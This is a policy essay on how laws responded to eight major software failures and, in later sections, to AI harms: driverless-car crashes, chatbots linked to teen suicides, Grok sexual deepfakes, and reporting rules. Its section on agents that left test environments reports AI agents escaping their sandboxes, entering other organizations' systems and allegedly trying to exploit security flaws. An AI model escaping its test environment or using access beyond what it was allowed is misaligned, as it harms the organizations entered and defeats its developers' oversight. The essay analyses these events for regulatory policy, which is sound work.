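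Toyota is the difficult case because NHTSA, a safety regulator, still produced no binding rule. But carmakers certified their own vehicles, so NHTSA had no approval to withhold. Some of the difference between car and aircraft regulation goes back to the industries' early history. In the lecture *Regulatory Tales*, Landwehr (2021) says the aircraft industry wanted federal oversight because passengers had to trust flying, while carmakers resisted it. Carmakers blamed accidents on drivers and worried that safety features would remind customers that driving was dangerous.

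The new rules also stayed within areas the regulators already oversaw. Regulation SCI did not even cover brokers such as Knight, and the 2020 Act covers only aviation. No agency gained responsibility for ordinary software, so these cases give little reason to expect regulation where no regulator exists.

### Outside attackers

The two failures that attackers exploited, the Morris worm and Log4Shell, led mainly to emergency response. CERT followed the worm, and an emergency directive and a review board followed Log4Shell. Neither led to a lasting duty for suppliers.

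Criminal law played a large part only after the Morris worm, when the attacker was an American student whom prosecutors could easily reach. It is much less useful against foreign attackers, such as the Iranian government hackers who exploited Log4Shell.

Whether a failure involved an attacker probably affects what kind of institution a government creates more than it affects suppliers' liability. Governments sometimes impose duties on suppliers even after an attack. After the SolarWinds attack, for example, President Biden ordered new requirements for companies that sold software to the government. The CrowdStrike, Toyota and Horizon failures involved no attacker and did not lead to such duties.

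### Makers, victims and repeated harm

No binding rule followed the CrowdStrike, Toyota or Fujitsu failures, although each involved a single, easily identified maker that victims could try to sue. Such a company may reduce the pressure for a rule by fixing its product quickly. CrowdStrike dealt with its main weaknesses within about a month, and Toyota installed brake overrides voluntarily.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) contrasts driverless cars with deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings. Uber suspended its driverless tests within nine days of a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, whereas deepfakes come from many anonymous users whom no single company controls. The study compared the risk from driverless cars in the six months before and after each of 17 events, including three fatal crashes and eight regulatory actions. The change in risk was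 not statistically significant for any of them. The study suggests that companies reacted so fast that each six-month period included both the shock and the response. That is possible, but six months of data may also be too little to detect a real effect.

Repeated harm matters most when it discredits the first explanation. Landwehr gives two examples from building codes. San Francisco refused to require earthquake resistance after the 1906 earthquake, and California's first such rule came after the 1925 Santa Barbara earthquake. Florida strengthened its codes after a hurricane in 1928, but not after the one that struck Miami in 1926. The 737 MAX is a similar case. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA relied on pilots to follow a new procedure, and the Ethiopian Airlines crash showed that this was not enough.

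In the Toyota and Horizon cases, an explanation other than faulty software remained plausible for each claim. A driver might have pressed the wrong pedal, and a subpostmaster might have stolen the money. Hundreds of similar claims did not settle what had happened in any one of them. CERT, by contrast, was created after a single worm.

Official investigations can strengthen or weaken the case for a rule. NASA found no electronic fault that explained the dangerous incidents in Toyotas, which gave NHTSA less reason to regulate the cars' software. The Boeing 737 MAX investigations, unlike the Log4Shell review, shaped a law because Congress was ready to legislate and could use their findings.

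Victims who organized mostly won remedies for themselves. The subpostmasters received compensation and had their convictions quashed, but have not yet changed the law on computer evidence. The MAX families had more influence on general rules. They lost the 2022 argument over crew alerts, but Congress ordered other safety improvements in return.

Earlier proposals explain what a new rule contains better than they explain whether it is adopted. GAO had recommended mandatory technology rules for exchanges ten years before Regulation SCI, and the FAA had been working on safety management since 2014. But people have proposed software liability since the 1960s without persuading Congress, while CERT and the MAX law's disclosure requirement apparently were not based on earlier proposals.

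### How much eight cases can prove

Nine yes-or-no features can combine in 512 ways, and eight failures can cover at most eight of those combinations. Many of the features also occur together. All four failures that caused deaths involved an identifiable maker, repeated harm and no attacker, so counting cases cannot separate the effects of these features. Neither of the two failures with attackers caused deaths or involved a licensing regulator or a single company to blame.

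The apparent importance of regulators could partly be luck. If lasting regulation had followed three of the eight failures at random, the chance of it following exactly the three that involved the FDA, the FAA and the SEC would be one in 56. But including the SEC and excluding NHTSA is easier to justify once the outcomes are known. If only the FDA and the FAA count as licensing regulators, the chance that both their cases would be among the three is about one in nine. A search through nine features could easily turn up a coincidence of that size.

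Several reforms also had other causes. The Therac-25 contributed little to the 1990 device law, and failures at exchanges contributed more to Regulation SCI than Knight did. If the device law is excluded, the pattern depends on the MAX and Regulation SCI.

The details of each case, such as what an agency could do without a new statute, are therefore better evidence than the count. They show how a regulator's powers could affect the result, though eight cases are too few to measure the size of the effect.

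### Research on disasters and policy

Political scientists have studied the same question with other kinds of disaster. In the best-known account, John Kingdon's, a major policy change usually needs a problem that people recognize, a workable proposal, and favorable politics at the same time, and a disaster provides only the first. Kingdon calls the short period when all three coincide a policy window.

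The 737 MAX had all three after the second crash. The CrowdStrike outage made a problem obvious, but no suitable proposal was ready because most American proposals on software liability covered flaws that attackers exploit. Kingdon also found that crises influenced transport policy more than health policy, which fits the different effects of the MAX and the Therac-25.

A political change can create an opportunity for new rules even without a disaster. In November 2026, Democrats won control of both houses of Congress. In *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity*, Starks (2026) expects this to bring tougher oversight of budget cuts at CISA and more attention to safeguards for AI.

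Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* examines how earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents acted as focusing events. The 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill did highly visible damage, and public anger ended 14 years of deadlock over a law on cleaning up spills. Birkland found that the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant led to less concrete results. Its effects were less tangible, and opinion on nuclear power was already sharply divided. A later review, *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, also concludes that focusing events work differently at different times and in different fields.

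The MAX crashes resemble the oil spill in that everyone could see the harm and Congress could act on it. Log4Shell is closer to Three Mile Island, because experts considered it extremely dangerous but knew of no catastrophe it had caused.

The legal scholar Wiener (2014), in *Recalibrating Risk*, lists factors that may affect the response to a crisis, including its severity, an identifiable victim or villain, surprise, repetition, how close the crisis feels, and the existing political and legal system. The last factor supports the idea that a failure's effects depend heavily on which regulators are already in place.

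Much of this research examines disasters that led to reform. In *Recalibrating risk*, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) acknowledge this about their own book on oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes. They wanted to learn how rules change after a crisis, so their cases cannot show how often crises change rules. They mention Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy as crises that perhaps produced little regulatory change, and the US acid rain program as a reform that happened without one.

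A large study of natural disasters avoided this problem by including countries whether or not they had reformed. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) covered 85 countries that had rated their own progress, from 1 to 5, on 22 activities to reduce disaster risk. It measured how much each country's average rating changed between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015. It then compared that change with the number of disasters in the first period and with the resulting deaths, economic losses and people affected, all relative to what was normal for the country.

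Countries that had suffered worse disasters did not improve more. The relationship was very weak and slightly negative, and allowing for income, starting scores and the type of disaster made little difference. Chile and Japan had both suffered unusually destructive disasters, but Chile's score rose by 0.85 points while Japan's hardly changed. About three-quarters of all the countries reported progress, so a reform that followed a disaster was not necessarily caused by it.

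These results are only a rough guide to software failures. Governments graded their own progress on a plan, which is different from passing a binding law. Floods also have no manufacturer to regulate. The study's averages could hide a single disaster that had a large effect, as the MAX crashes did.

Research on AI incidents also suggests that legal change is uncommon. In *What Comes After Harm?* (2025), Xiao, Zou and colleagues used a language model to classify the responses to 1,060 incidents in a public database. The organization responsible made a statement in 51 percent of cases. Only 7 percent involved legal or policy change, 6 percent mentioned compensation, and 4 percent ended with the withdrawal of a product or feature.

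The 7 percent figure includes companies' internal policies, so the share that led to new laws is even smaller. When the researchers checked a sample, the language model had identified the type of response correctly 87 percent of the time. A 13 percent error rate is large compared with a 7 percent category, so the exact figure is unreliable. The database also relies mainly on news reports, which may miss quiet settlements and rules that arrive years later.

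### What makes a change last

Once a government or company has made a change, its survival depends partly on the form it took.

| Form | What lasted | What ended, stalled or never took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | The 1990 device law, the computer-crime law and the 2020 aircraft law | The 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents still lacks its main rule |
| Agency rule | The FDA's design controls, in a new form, and Regulation SCI | NHTSA apparently never adopted its brake-override rule |
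| Executive order or White House memo | The order for a Cyber Safety Review Board, but only on paper | Mandatory attestation ended in January 2026 |
| Advisory board | None of those in these cases | The Cyber Safety Review Board lost its members in January 2025 |
| Organization with daily work | CERT and FIRST | None of those in these cases |
| Voluntary practice | Carmakers' brake overrides | The SEC replaced its voluntary inspections of exchanges with a binding rule |

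Statutes last partly because Congress finds it hard to repeal them. But a statute may do little until an agency writes the detailed rules. In July 2026, CISA expected to finish the incident-reporting rule by September, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026) reports that the rule was still awaiting White House review on November 10. Congress had required the reports more than four and a half years earlier.

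Congress also gives some statutes an end date, so they expire if it doesn't renew them in time. In November 2026, associations of infrastructure operators asked Congress for a ten-year renewal of a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats, according to *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* (Geller, 2026).

An agency that wants to cancel a finished rule must give good reasons. In 1977, NHTSA proposed that new cars protect people automatically, with airbags or with seat belts that fastened themselves. The Reagan administration rescinded the rule before it took effect, and insurance companies sued. Landwehr recounts that the Supreme Court unanimously found the decision "arbitrary and capricious", and car buyers eventually got the protection.

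Congress can overrule an agency more easily. In 1974, NHTSA required a device that stopped a car from starting until the driver fastened the seat belt. Drivers hated it, and Congress quickly abolished the requirement. Proposed rules have even less protection than finished ones. For example, the SEC withdrew its plan to extend Regulation SCI to large brokers.

A memo had created mandatory attestation, so the White House needed only another memo to end it. Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026) points out that the government had already dropped a plan to write the requirement into federal procurement regulations. Such regulations would probably have taken longer to undo. The new memo, OMB's *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026), still refers agencies to the NIST framework on which attestation relied, but vendors no longer have a general duty to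 say they follow it.

Industry hostility does not fully explain the decision. Lipner, who heads the software industry group SAFECode, writes in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that its members' main concern was that attestation covered too few of NIST's practices. Lipner adds that the group did not find it "especially burdensome". But few people had a strong reason to defend attestation. *Persistent Unilateral Action*, a theoretical paper on presidential power, argues that a president's action is more likely to endure if it changes the relative strength of the groups for and against it. Attestation had little time to do that, whereas CERT's work quickly became useful to people who ran networks.

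The comparison somewhat understates how long presidential action can last, because the main examples come from one administration and ended under its successor from the other party. Some executive orders last much longer. *To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (Thrower, 2017) examines why their lifespans differ, but also stresses how easily a later administration can change them.

Advisory boards are particularly easy to shut down, even long-standing ones created after many deaths. The dismissals that emptied the Cyber Safety Review Board also removed the members of an aviation committee, according to Corporate Compliance Insights' *Federal Cyber Safety Review Board Sacked*. The government had set up that committee more than three decades earlier, after the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am airliner killed more than 250 people.

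In September 2026, Senator Ed Markey proposed a stronger replacement for the Cyber Safety Review Board, which was not established by statute and could not compel witnesses to testify. His bill would create a board to investigate cyberattacks by AI agents. The board could compel testimony and would have five members, no more than three from the same party, each confirmed by the Senate for a five-year term (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). A president could still leave its seats empty.

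Even an agency with a firm legal basis can lose staff and, with them, some of its capacity to use its powers. *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce* (Starks, 2026) reports that about 1,000 people have left CISA under the Trump administration, and that House Democrats have proposed a law requiring the agency to assess whether it has the staff it needs.

Voluntary practices survive when they are cheap to maintain and the people responsible benefit from them. Carmakers had little reason to remove brake overrides after installing them. Programs that depend on customers rewarding good security have done worse. In the 1980s the US government began rating the security of computer systems that companies submitted, hoping that military buyers would favor those with good ratings. It had issued 85 certificates by 2000. Landwehr blames slow evaluations, too few rated products for buyers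 to choose from, and customers who preferred new features. Attestation also relied on the government's power as a customer, and it lasted much less time than the rating program.

### Lasting rules and actual safety

A rule can pass the five-year test without doing much good. US carmakers had to install seat belts from 1968, but in 1983 well under 20 percent of people wore them, according to Landwehr's figures. By 2020 the rate was over 90 percent, after nearly every state had made wearing them compulsory.

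The reporting duty in the 1990 device law also started poorly, because many hospitals did not know about it. Regulation seems to have worked better in aviation, where fatal airline accidents have become much rarer over decades, although improved aircraft technology may also have contributed. Crashes are now so rare that counting them cannot yet show the effect of the 2020 Act.

Some failures that led to no new rule may not have needed one, and Toyota is the best example. After NASA's result, and with brake overrides already in most new cars, an official could reasonably decide that a new software standard would add little. Barr's evidence that the code could fail dangerously is a good argument for such a standard.

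This defense is weaker for CrowdStrike. Congress held one hearing and never seriously considered requiring vendors to release such updates in stages, so its inaction is poor evidence that existing law was good enough.

The defense fails almost completely for Horizon, because hardly anyone in the Lords debate argued that courts were right to presume that computers work.

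## Harm caused by AI systems: the legal response so far and what the record suggests

AI systems have caused harm both in fields with a safety regulator, such as driving, and in fields without one, such as chatbots. This allows a rough test of the pattern in the eight software failures, though almost all of the legal responses are less than five years old.

### Driverless cars and driver assistance

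On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her correctly or predicted her path. Uber had designed the system to leave emergency braking to the operator, who was looking down toward a phone until about one second before the crash.

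The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. Arizona prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, but they charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation.

The NTSB wanted NHTSA to require companies testing driverless cars on public roads to submit a safety self-assessment. NHTSA (2020) declined, saying that developers did not agree on how to evaluate such information and that voluntary disclosure was "the best and quickest way" to achieve transparency and safety.

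In June 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered companies to report crashes. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) describes the current version of the order, which covers both driverless cars and driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed while a human supervises. A company must report a crash within five days if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash and the crash killed someone, sent someone to a hospital, set off an airbag, or involved the car striking someone such as a pedestrian. Companies report many less serious driverless crashes monthly. The duty begins when a company hears of an alleged crash, even if it has not verified the facts.

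In 2025 NHTSA relaxed the order but kept it in place. Some people had expected the Trump administration to repeal it, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. Companies can ask the agency to keep their descriptions of crashes confidential. Consumer Reports (2026) criticized this because the descriptions help outsiders understand what happened.

NHTSA's crash-reporting order counts as a lasting change because it passed its fifth anniversary in June 2026 and has informed many of the agency's investigations. No single crash clearly caused it. The order is less secure than a regulation, though. NHTSA had intended to propose a permanent rule before the order was due to expire in April 2026, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to propose rule codifying crash reporting requirements*. In May 2026 the agency was still planning the rule and asking the White House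 budget office to reinstate approval to collect the crash reports.

The order helped expose Cruise, a General Motors company that ran driverless cars, for hiding part of an accident. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. The company's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. Cruise later paid the agency $1.5 million and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report.

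California acted much faster because companies needed its permission to operate driverless cars. The state suspended Cruise's permits 22 days after the accident, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Arizona had no comparable application process when Uber's car killed the woman in Tempe.

Courts have applied existing product liability law to driver assistance. In 2019 a Tesla with Autopilot engaged ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, while the driver reached for a dropped phone. The car killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured Dillon Angulo. Tesla blamed the driver, but in August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found the company one-third responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. As with the Toyota verdict, the jury awarded money but set no general standard for designing such software.

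### Chatbots and minors

No agency approves a chatbot before the public uses it, so families who blamed chatbots for their children's deaths went to court. In February 2024, 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III of Florida died by suicide after months of intense conversations with chatbot characters on the app Character.AI. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google, which had licensed the company's technology and hired its founders.

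The companies argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech and that the app was not a product. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the suit to proceed. She treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about its design, such as its lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. She was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech.

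The ruling lets families challenge a chatbot's design without asking a court to judge every sentence it writes. But design may be hard to separate from content, because a chatbot's danger to a child often comes from what it writes. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle Garcia's suit and several others in January 2026, before an appeals court could examine the question. Other courts may follow Conway's reasoning but are not bound by it.

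The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in California in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide and discussed methods with him. OpenAI denied causing his death and said that ChatGPT had repeatedly directed him to seek help. As in the Toyota cases, the parties dispute whether the software caused the harm. Here, however, the conversations survive as evidence of exactly what the software wrote, although they cannot establish whether Raine would have lived without it.

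State legislators responded faster than the courts. A California law in force since January 2026 requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for dealing with users' suicidal thoughts. If a company knows a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours that they are talking to software. A person harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. The bill was introduced three months after Garcia filed her suit, and Garcia campaigned for it, so the deaths very probably inspired it. Character.AI separately stopped minors from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025.

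People harmed by an AI system recover little by suing a company that cannot pay. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. It had more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. In December, the company announced that a buyer had won its platform at auction for just over $32 million, subject to court approval. In a US bankruptcy, lenders with collateral normally collect first, and injured people share what is left with other creditors.

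The bankruptcy had causes besides the lawsuits. Character.AI's chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds," according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing that mentions high costs first and then possible liabilities from litigation. The company might have failed even without the lawsuits, and claimants would then have faced the same shortage of money.

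A sale can also separate a product from the company that owes compensation for the harm it caused. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that two days after the filing, a coalition of state attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that any sale had to address child safety, age checks and privacy. For some families, the only practical source of compensation may be a claim against a wealthier company, such as Google, but they would have to prove that Google itself contributed to the harm.

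### Sexual deepfakes

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. Grok produced sexualized images of women who had not consented, and some of children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days. British and European regulators opened investigations in January 2026, and the company restricted the feature.

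In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the EU's AI Act, mainly to simplify it and delay some of its duties. The proposal did not include a ban on apps that create fake nude images, but legislators added one after the Grok scandal. The ban has applied since December 2, 2026, and also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

The scandal very probably caused the ban, or at least determined its timing. The ban addresses the exact harm involved in the scandal and was not in the original proposal, and a suitable bill was already under consideration. The ban is narrow, and industry obtained a delay on much broader rules in the same amendment, which postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028.

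In the United States, the Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a federal crime to publish intimate images, including realistic fakes, without consent. It gave platforms until May 2026 to set up a system for removing such images within 48 hours of a complaint. The law targets the people who post the images and the sites that host them, whereas the European ban also covers the makers of the software.

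### Agents that left their test environments

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had left their test environments and gained access to other organizations' systems. Google reported a similar incident in September, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026).

On August 2, the European Commission gained powers to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, found the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. Fines could reach 3 percent of yearly sales. A spokesperson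 would confirm only that the Commission was "currently assessing" the replies, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies, because it exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market. Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry told Euronews that treating an escape during testing as putting an agent into service was "a bit of a stretch". A Commission official answered that the AI Office would not enforce the Act during testing, but could do so once a model escaped and affected the EU market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports both statements.

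The Commission has also told Soares that the duty to assess and reduce serious risks applies "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training. This is broader than the anonymous official's position, because a company could then breach the duty by planning a test badly, even if nothing escaped. The Act would work more like liability law if enforcement had to wait for an escape. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that models used only inside a company may still be covered, though no court has settled the question.

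Scannell's reading has a good basis in the Act's design, since much of the Act depends on whether a company places a product on the market. But it would leave a strange gap, because a company would have fewer duties for an unreleased model than for a released one, even though the unreleased model could be more capable and have fewer safeguards.

US authorities have relied on older laws. The FTC reportedly demanded documents about safety incidents from both companies in October 2026, and a nonprofit has sued OpenAI under California's computer-crime law. OpenAI calls the suit meritless. The Morris ruling shows why such laws are hard to use. It still required an intent to enter other people's computers, and a company whose agent broke in during a test can say it had no such intent.

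### Reporting rules written before a disaster

Most of the earlier software rules followed harm, but legislators wrote several AI laws mainly in anticipation of it. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. California's law on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, took effect in January 2026, and New York has passed a similar one. All three require companies to report certain incidents.

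| Rule | What a company must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incidents that the system caused or probably caused | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the gravest cases |
| California frontier law | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
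| New York frontier law | Safety incidents | 72 hours |
| NHTSA crash order | Crashes that meet listed criteria | 5 days for serious crashes; monthly for others |

The guide *EU AI Act serious incident reporting* gives the EU deadlines for high-risk systems, and Foxxe Labs' *New York's AI Safety Reporting Law Sets Benchmark* gives the New York figure. The duties differ more than the deadlines suggest, because each law defines "incident" differently.

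The EU Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a grave disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The list does not include purely financial loss. DLA Piper (2025) reports that companies have criticized the definition's terms as vague. California's definition is narrower on loss of control over a model, which counts only if it causes death or injury. If an agent broke into a company's servers and took up a month of staff time, the incident might therefore not qualify in California.

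The first months of enforcement have shown the effect of a vague reporting threshold. OpenAI told the AI Office about the breach of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, but did not file a formal report on another incident involving the software registry RubyGems. Independent researchers made the RubyGems incident public and claimed that OpenAI's agents had tried to exploit security flaws, which OpenAI said it could not confirm. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* suggests that the company may be interpreting its reporting duty narrowly. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

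The Commission has tried to make reporting easier with a standard form, and a report does not count as an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Hospitals had a similar protection under the 1990 device law, but many still failed to report, partly because they did not know they had to, which AI companies can hardly claim.

It is too early to say whether laws written in advance work better. Such laws already meant that the Commission could demand information about the test escapes without first asking legislators for new powers, whereas the Cyber Safety Review Board had to rely on cooperation after Log4Shell. But as of July 2025 only the EU and China had adopted such reporting duties for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), so there is little experience to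 learn from.

### Which earlier failures these cases resemble

Of the AI systems, driverless cars most resemble the Therac-25 and the 737 MAX. They can kill, each has an identifiable maker, and public authorities already regulate the roads. In both the Uber crash and the MAX crashes, the last protection against a software error was a person who might not react in time. Boeing assumed that pilots would correct an unwanted MCAS command within seconds, and Uber assumed that an operator with little to do would stay alert.

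Regulators' responses to self-driving cars fit the pattern in the earlier failures. California's permit system let it take Cruise off the road within weeks, much as aviation authorities grounded the MAX. NHTSA, which had no permit to withhold, chose to require crash reports rather than checks before deployment.

Cases of chatbots harming minors resemble the Therac-25 case in that people were injured, and the case of the Horizon accounting system in that the explanations are disputed. No regulator licenses chatbots, so the pattern in earlier cases would predict little binding regulation. California's law is a modest counterexample, since it requires warnings and a safety procedure but not approval of the chatbot. Children may also attract a kind of sympathy that Toyota's drivers, whom the company could accuse of pressing the wrong pedal, did not.

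The agent incidents resemble the Morris worm more than Log4Shell. In each case, a program went further than its makers intended, and the known harm was mainly to the organizations it entered. But Morris was a student, and prosecutors could treat him as the attacker, separate from the companies that had supplied the flawed software. When an AI company's own agent breaks in, it is hard to separate the developer from the apparent intruder, so the public may find it harder to direct its anger at anyone other than the supplier.

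The CrowdStrike outage is the best comparison for an AI failure on that scale, which has not yet happened. Suppose an AI company changes a model that thousands of businesses use to process orders, and the new version processes them incorrectly for a day without any visible error. Nobody is injured, every customer has the same fault at once, and each contract caps the company's liability. Unless a customer could prove gross negligence or fraud, it would probably have to bear most of its own loss.

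Log4Shell is a better guide to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their developers, like Log4j's, may not know who uses their work and cannot force users to install a safer version. But some are wealthy companies, so the argument for sparing unpaid volunteers from liability does not always apply.

### Where the comparison fails

Investigators eventually reproduced the Therac-25's Tyler fault by typing quickly, and CrowdStrike could identify the missing field in its sensor. An AI model may answer the same question differently each time, and developers cannot trace a harmful answer to a single line of its code. They can retrain the model, but this may change its behavior in other cases. A claimant who must show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm therefore has a harder task than one who can point to a missing check.

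The cause of the injury can be just as uncertain. A suicide, unlike a radiation burn, usually has several possible causes. The EU's new Product Liability Directive eases the burden of proof when a product is technically complex, which may help with questions about how a model works but will help much less with questions about the state of mind of a child who has died.

Open-weight models are also hard to withdraw, because no regulator can recall every copy once people have downloaded them. By contrast, the FAA could ground the MAX, CrowdStrike could withdraw its faulty file, and a developer can shut off a model that runs on its own servers. Rules on releasing open-weight models may therefore matter more than powers to act afterwards.

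AI products also often involve several companies. One develops the model, another adapts it, a third builds an app, and a business or individual decides how to use it. Each can blame the others. An app maker can say that the model was faulty, and the model's developer can answer that the app removed its safeguards. Boeing could not plausibly claim that another company had designed MCAS. The dispute matters to victims because the company most clearly at fault may not have the money to compensate them, as Character.AI's bankruptcy shows.

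A company whose AI model escapes during testing could try to avoid liability by arguing that the model left its control against the company's will. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Product Liability Directive allows manufacturers to make this argument. If the defense succeeded whenever a company had not wanted its model to escape, it would excuse the failure that a test environment is supposed to prevent. Gori asks whether regulators should instead look at what the company did to prevent the escape.

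### What the record suggests for AI rules

If governments want to learn from AI incidents, investigators need the power to demand logs, test results and access to the model. CrowdStrike controlled most of the public evidence about its own outage, and Cruise left the worst part of its accident out of its report. A bill introduced in September 2026 would address this in the United States by creating an AI incident board with power to compel testimony. But an investigation is most useful when another body can turn its findings into legal duties. The NTSB investigated the Uber death thoroughly, and NHTSA still turned down its main request.

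Investigators also need enough staff. Shortly before its enforcement powers began, the AI Office had about 140 employees, 40 of whom worked on safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. That is about the size of the FAA office that mainly oversaw Boeing's airliners in 2021. Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen* that the Commission plans to expand its capacity to evaluate models by 2027.

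Reporting duties should probably begin with an observable event rather than a proven cause. For high-risk systems in the EU, the deadlines start once the company has found a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one (Taylor Wessing, 2025). AECL insisted that the Therac-25 could not overdose anyone, so under this rule the deadline might never have started after the injury in Marietta. A duty like NHTSA's, which begins with an allegation, would have been harder to avoid.

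Reports of near misses are also worth collecting if someone has time to read them. The blown fuses on the Therac-20 in Chicago were harmless signs of the bug that killed two people in Tyler. NHTSA has rejected calls for near-miss reports because the reports would add to the burden on companies. The FDA's backlog of malfunction reports showed that this concern is reasonable. For AI agents, companies could start with a narrower category, such as any unauthorized access to a system outside the test, whether or not it did damage.

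The choice of legal instrument depends on how long the rule has to last. An executive order or agency order can take effect quickly, which helps when the technology changes within months. If legislators want vendors to build permanent safety teams around a duty, the history of software attestation suggests using a statute or a finalized regulation. But Congress can override state statutes, and in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

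Legislators need to decide explicitly whether AI companies must pay for financial losses. None of the eight earlier failures led to a rule that made software makers pay for such losses, and Europe's directive does not cover businesses' own losses. If legislators do nothing, a company whose systems an AI agent has entered will have to rely on contracts, its insurance, or computer-crime laws that may require proof of intent. If they do make AI companies liable, they will also have to decide who may sue and for how much. They could also require insurance so that there is money to pay a judgment.

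### The case against legislating after one incident

The first explanation of an accident is often wrong. AECL suspected a switch just after the Therac-25 accident in Hamilton, so a law written then might have required better switches. Lawmakers acting when suspicion of Toyota's software was at its height might have regulated code, although the undisputed deaths involved floor mats and pedals.

A single shocking case can also draw attention away from more common harms, and a detailed rule may be obsolete before it takes effect. NHTSA made a similar argument in 2020, saying there was not yet an agreed way to judge a driverless system's safety. Companies sometimes fix the problem themselves, as CrowdStrike did when it began releasing its files in stages. In those cases, a new law mainly adds costs, which small developers may be less able to afford than large ones.

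These objections are strongest against rules that prescribe a particular design, and weaker against a duty to keep logs or report incidents, because that information is useful whichever explanation turns out to be right. They also depend on the cause being uncertain. With the Grok images, it was clear without a long investigation what the software had done and whom it had harmed, so a quick, narrow ban carried less risk of solving the wrong problem.

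Waiting for a failure to recur before acting can also do harm. The FAA let the MAX keep flying after the Lion Air crash, and 157 more people died in a second crash. In a similar case involving AI, a regulator could temporarily restrict the system while investigators looked for the cause, and make a permanent rule only after they found it.
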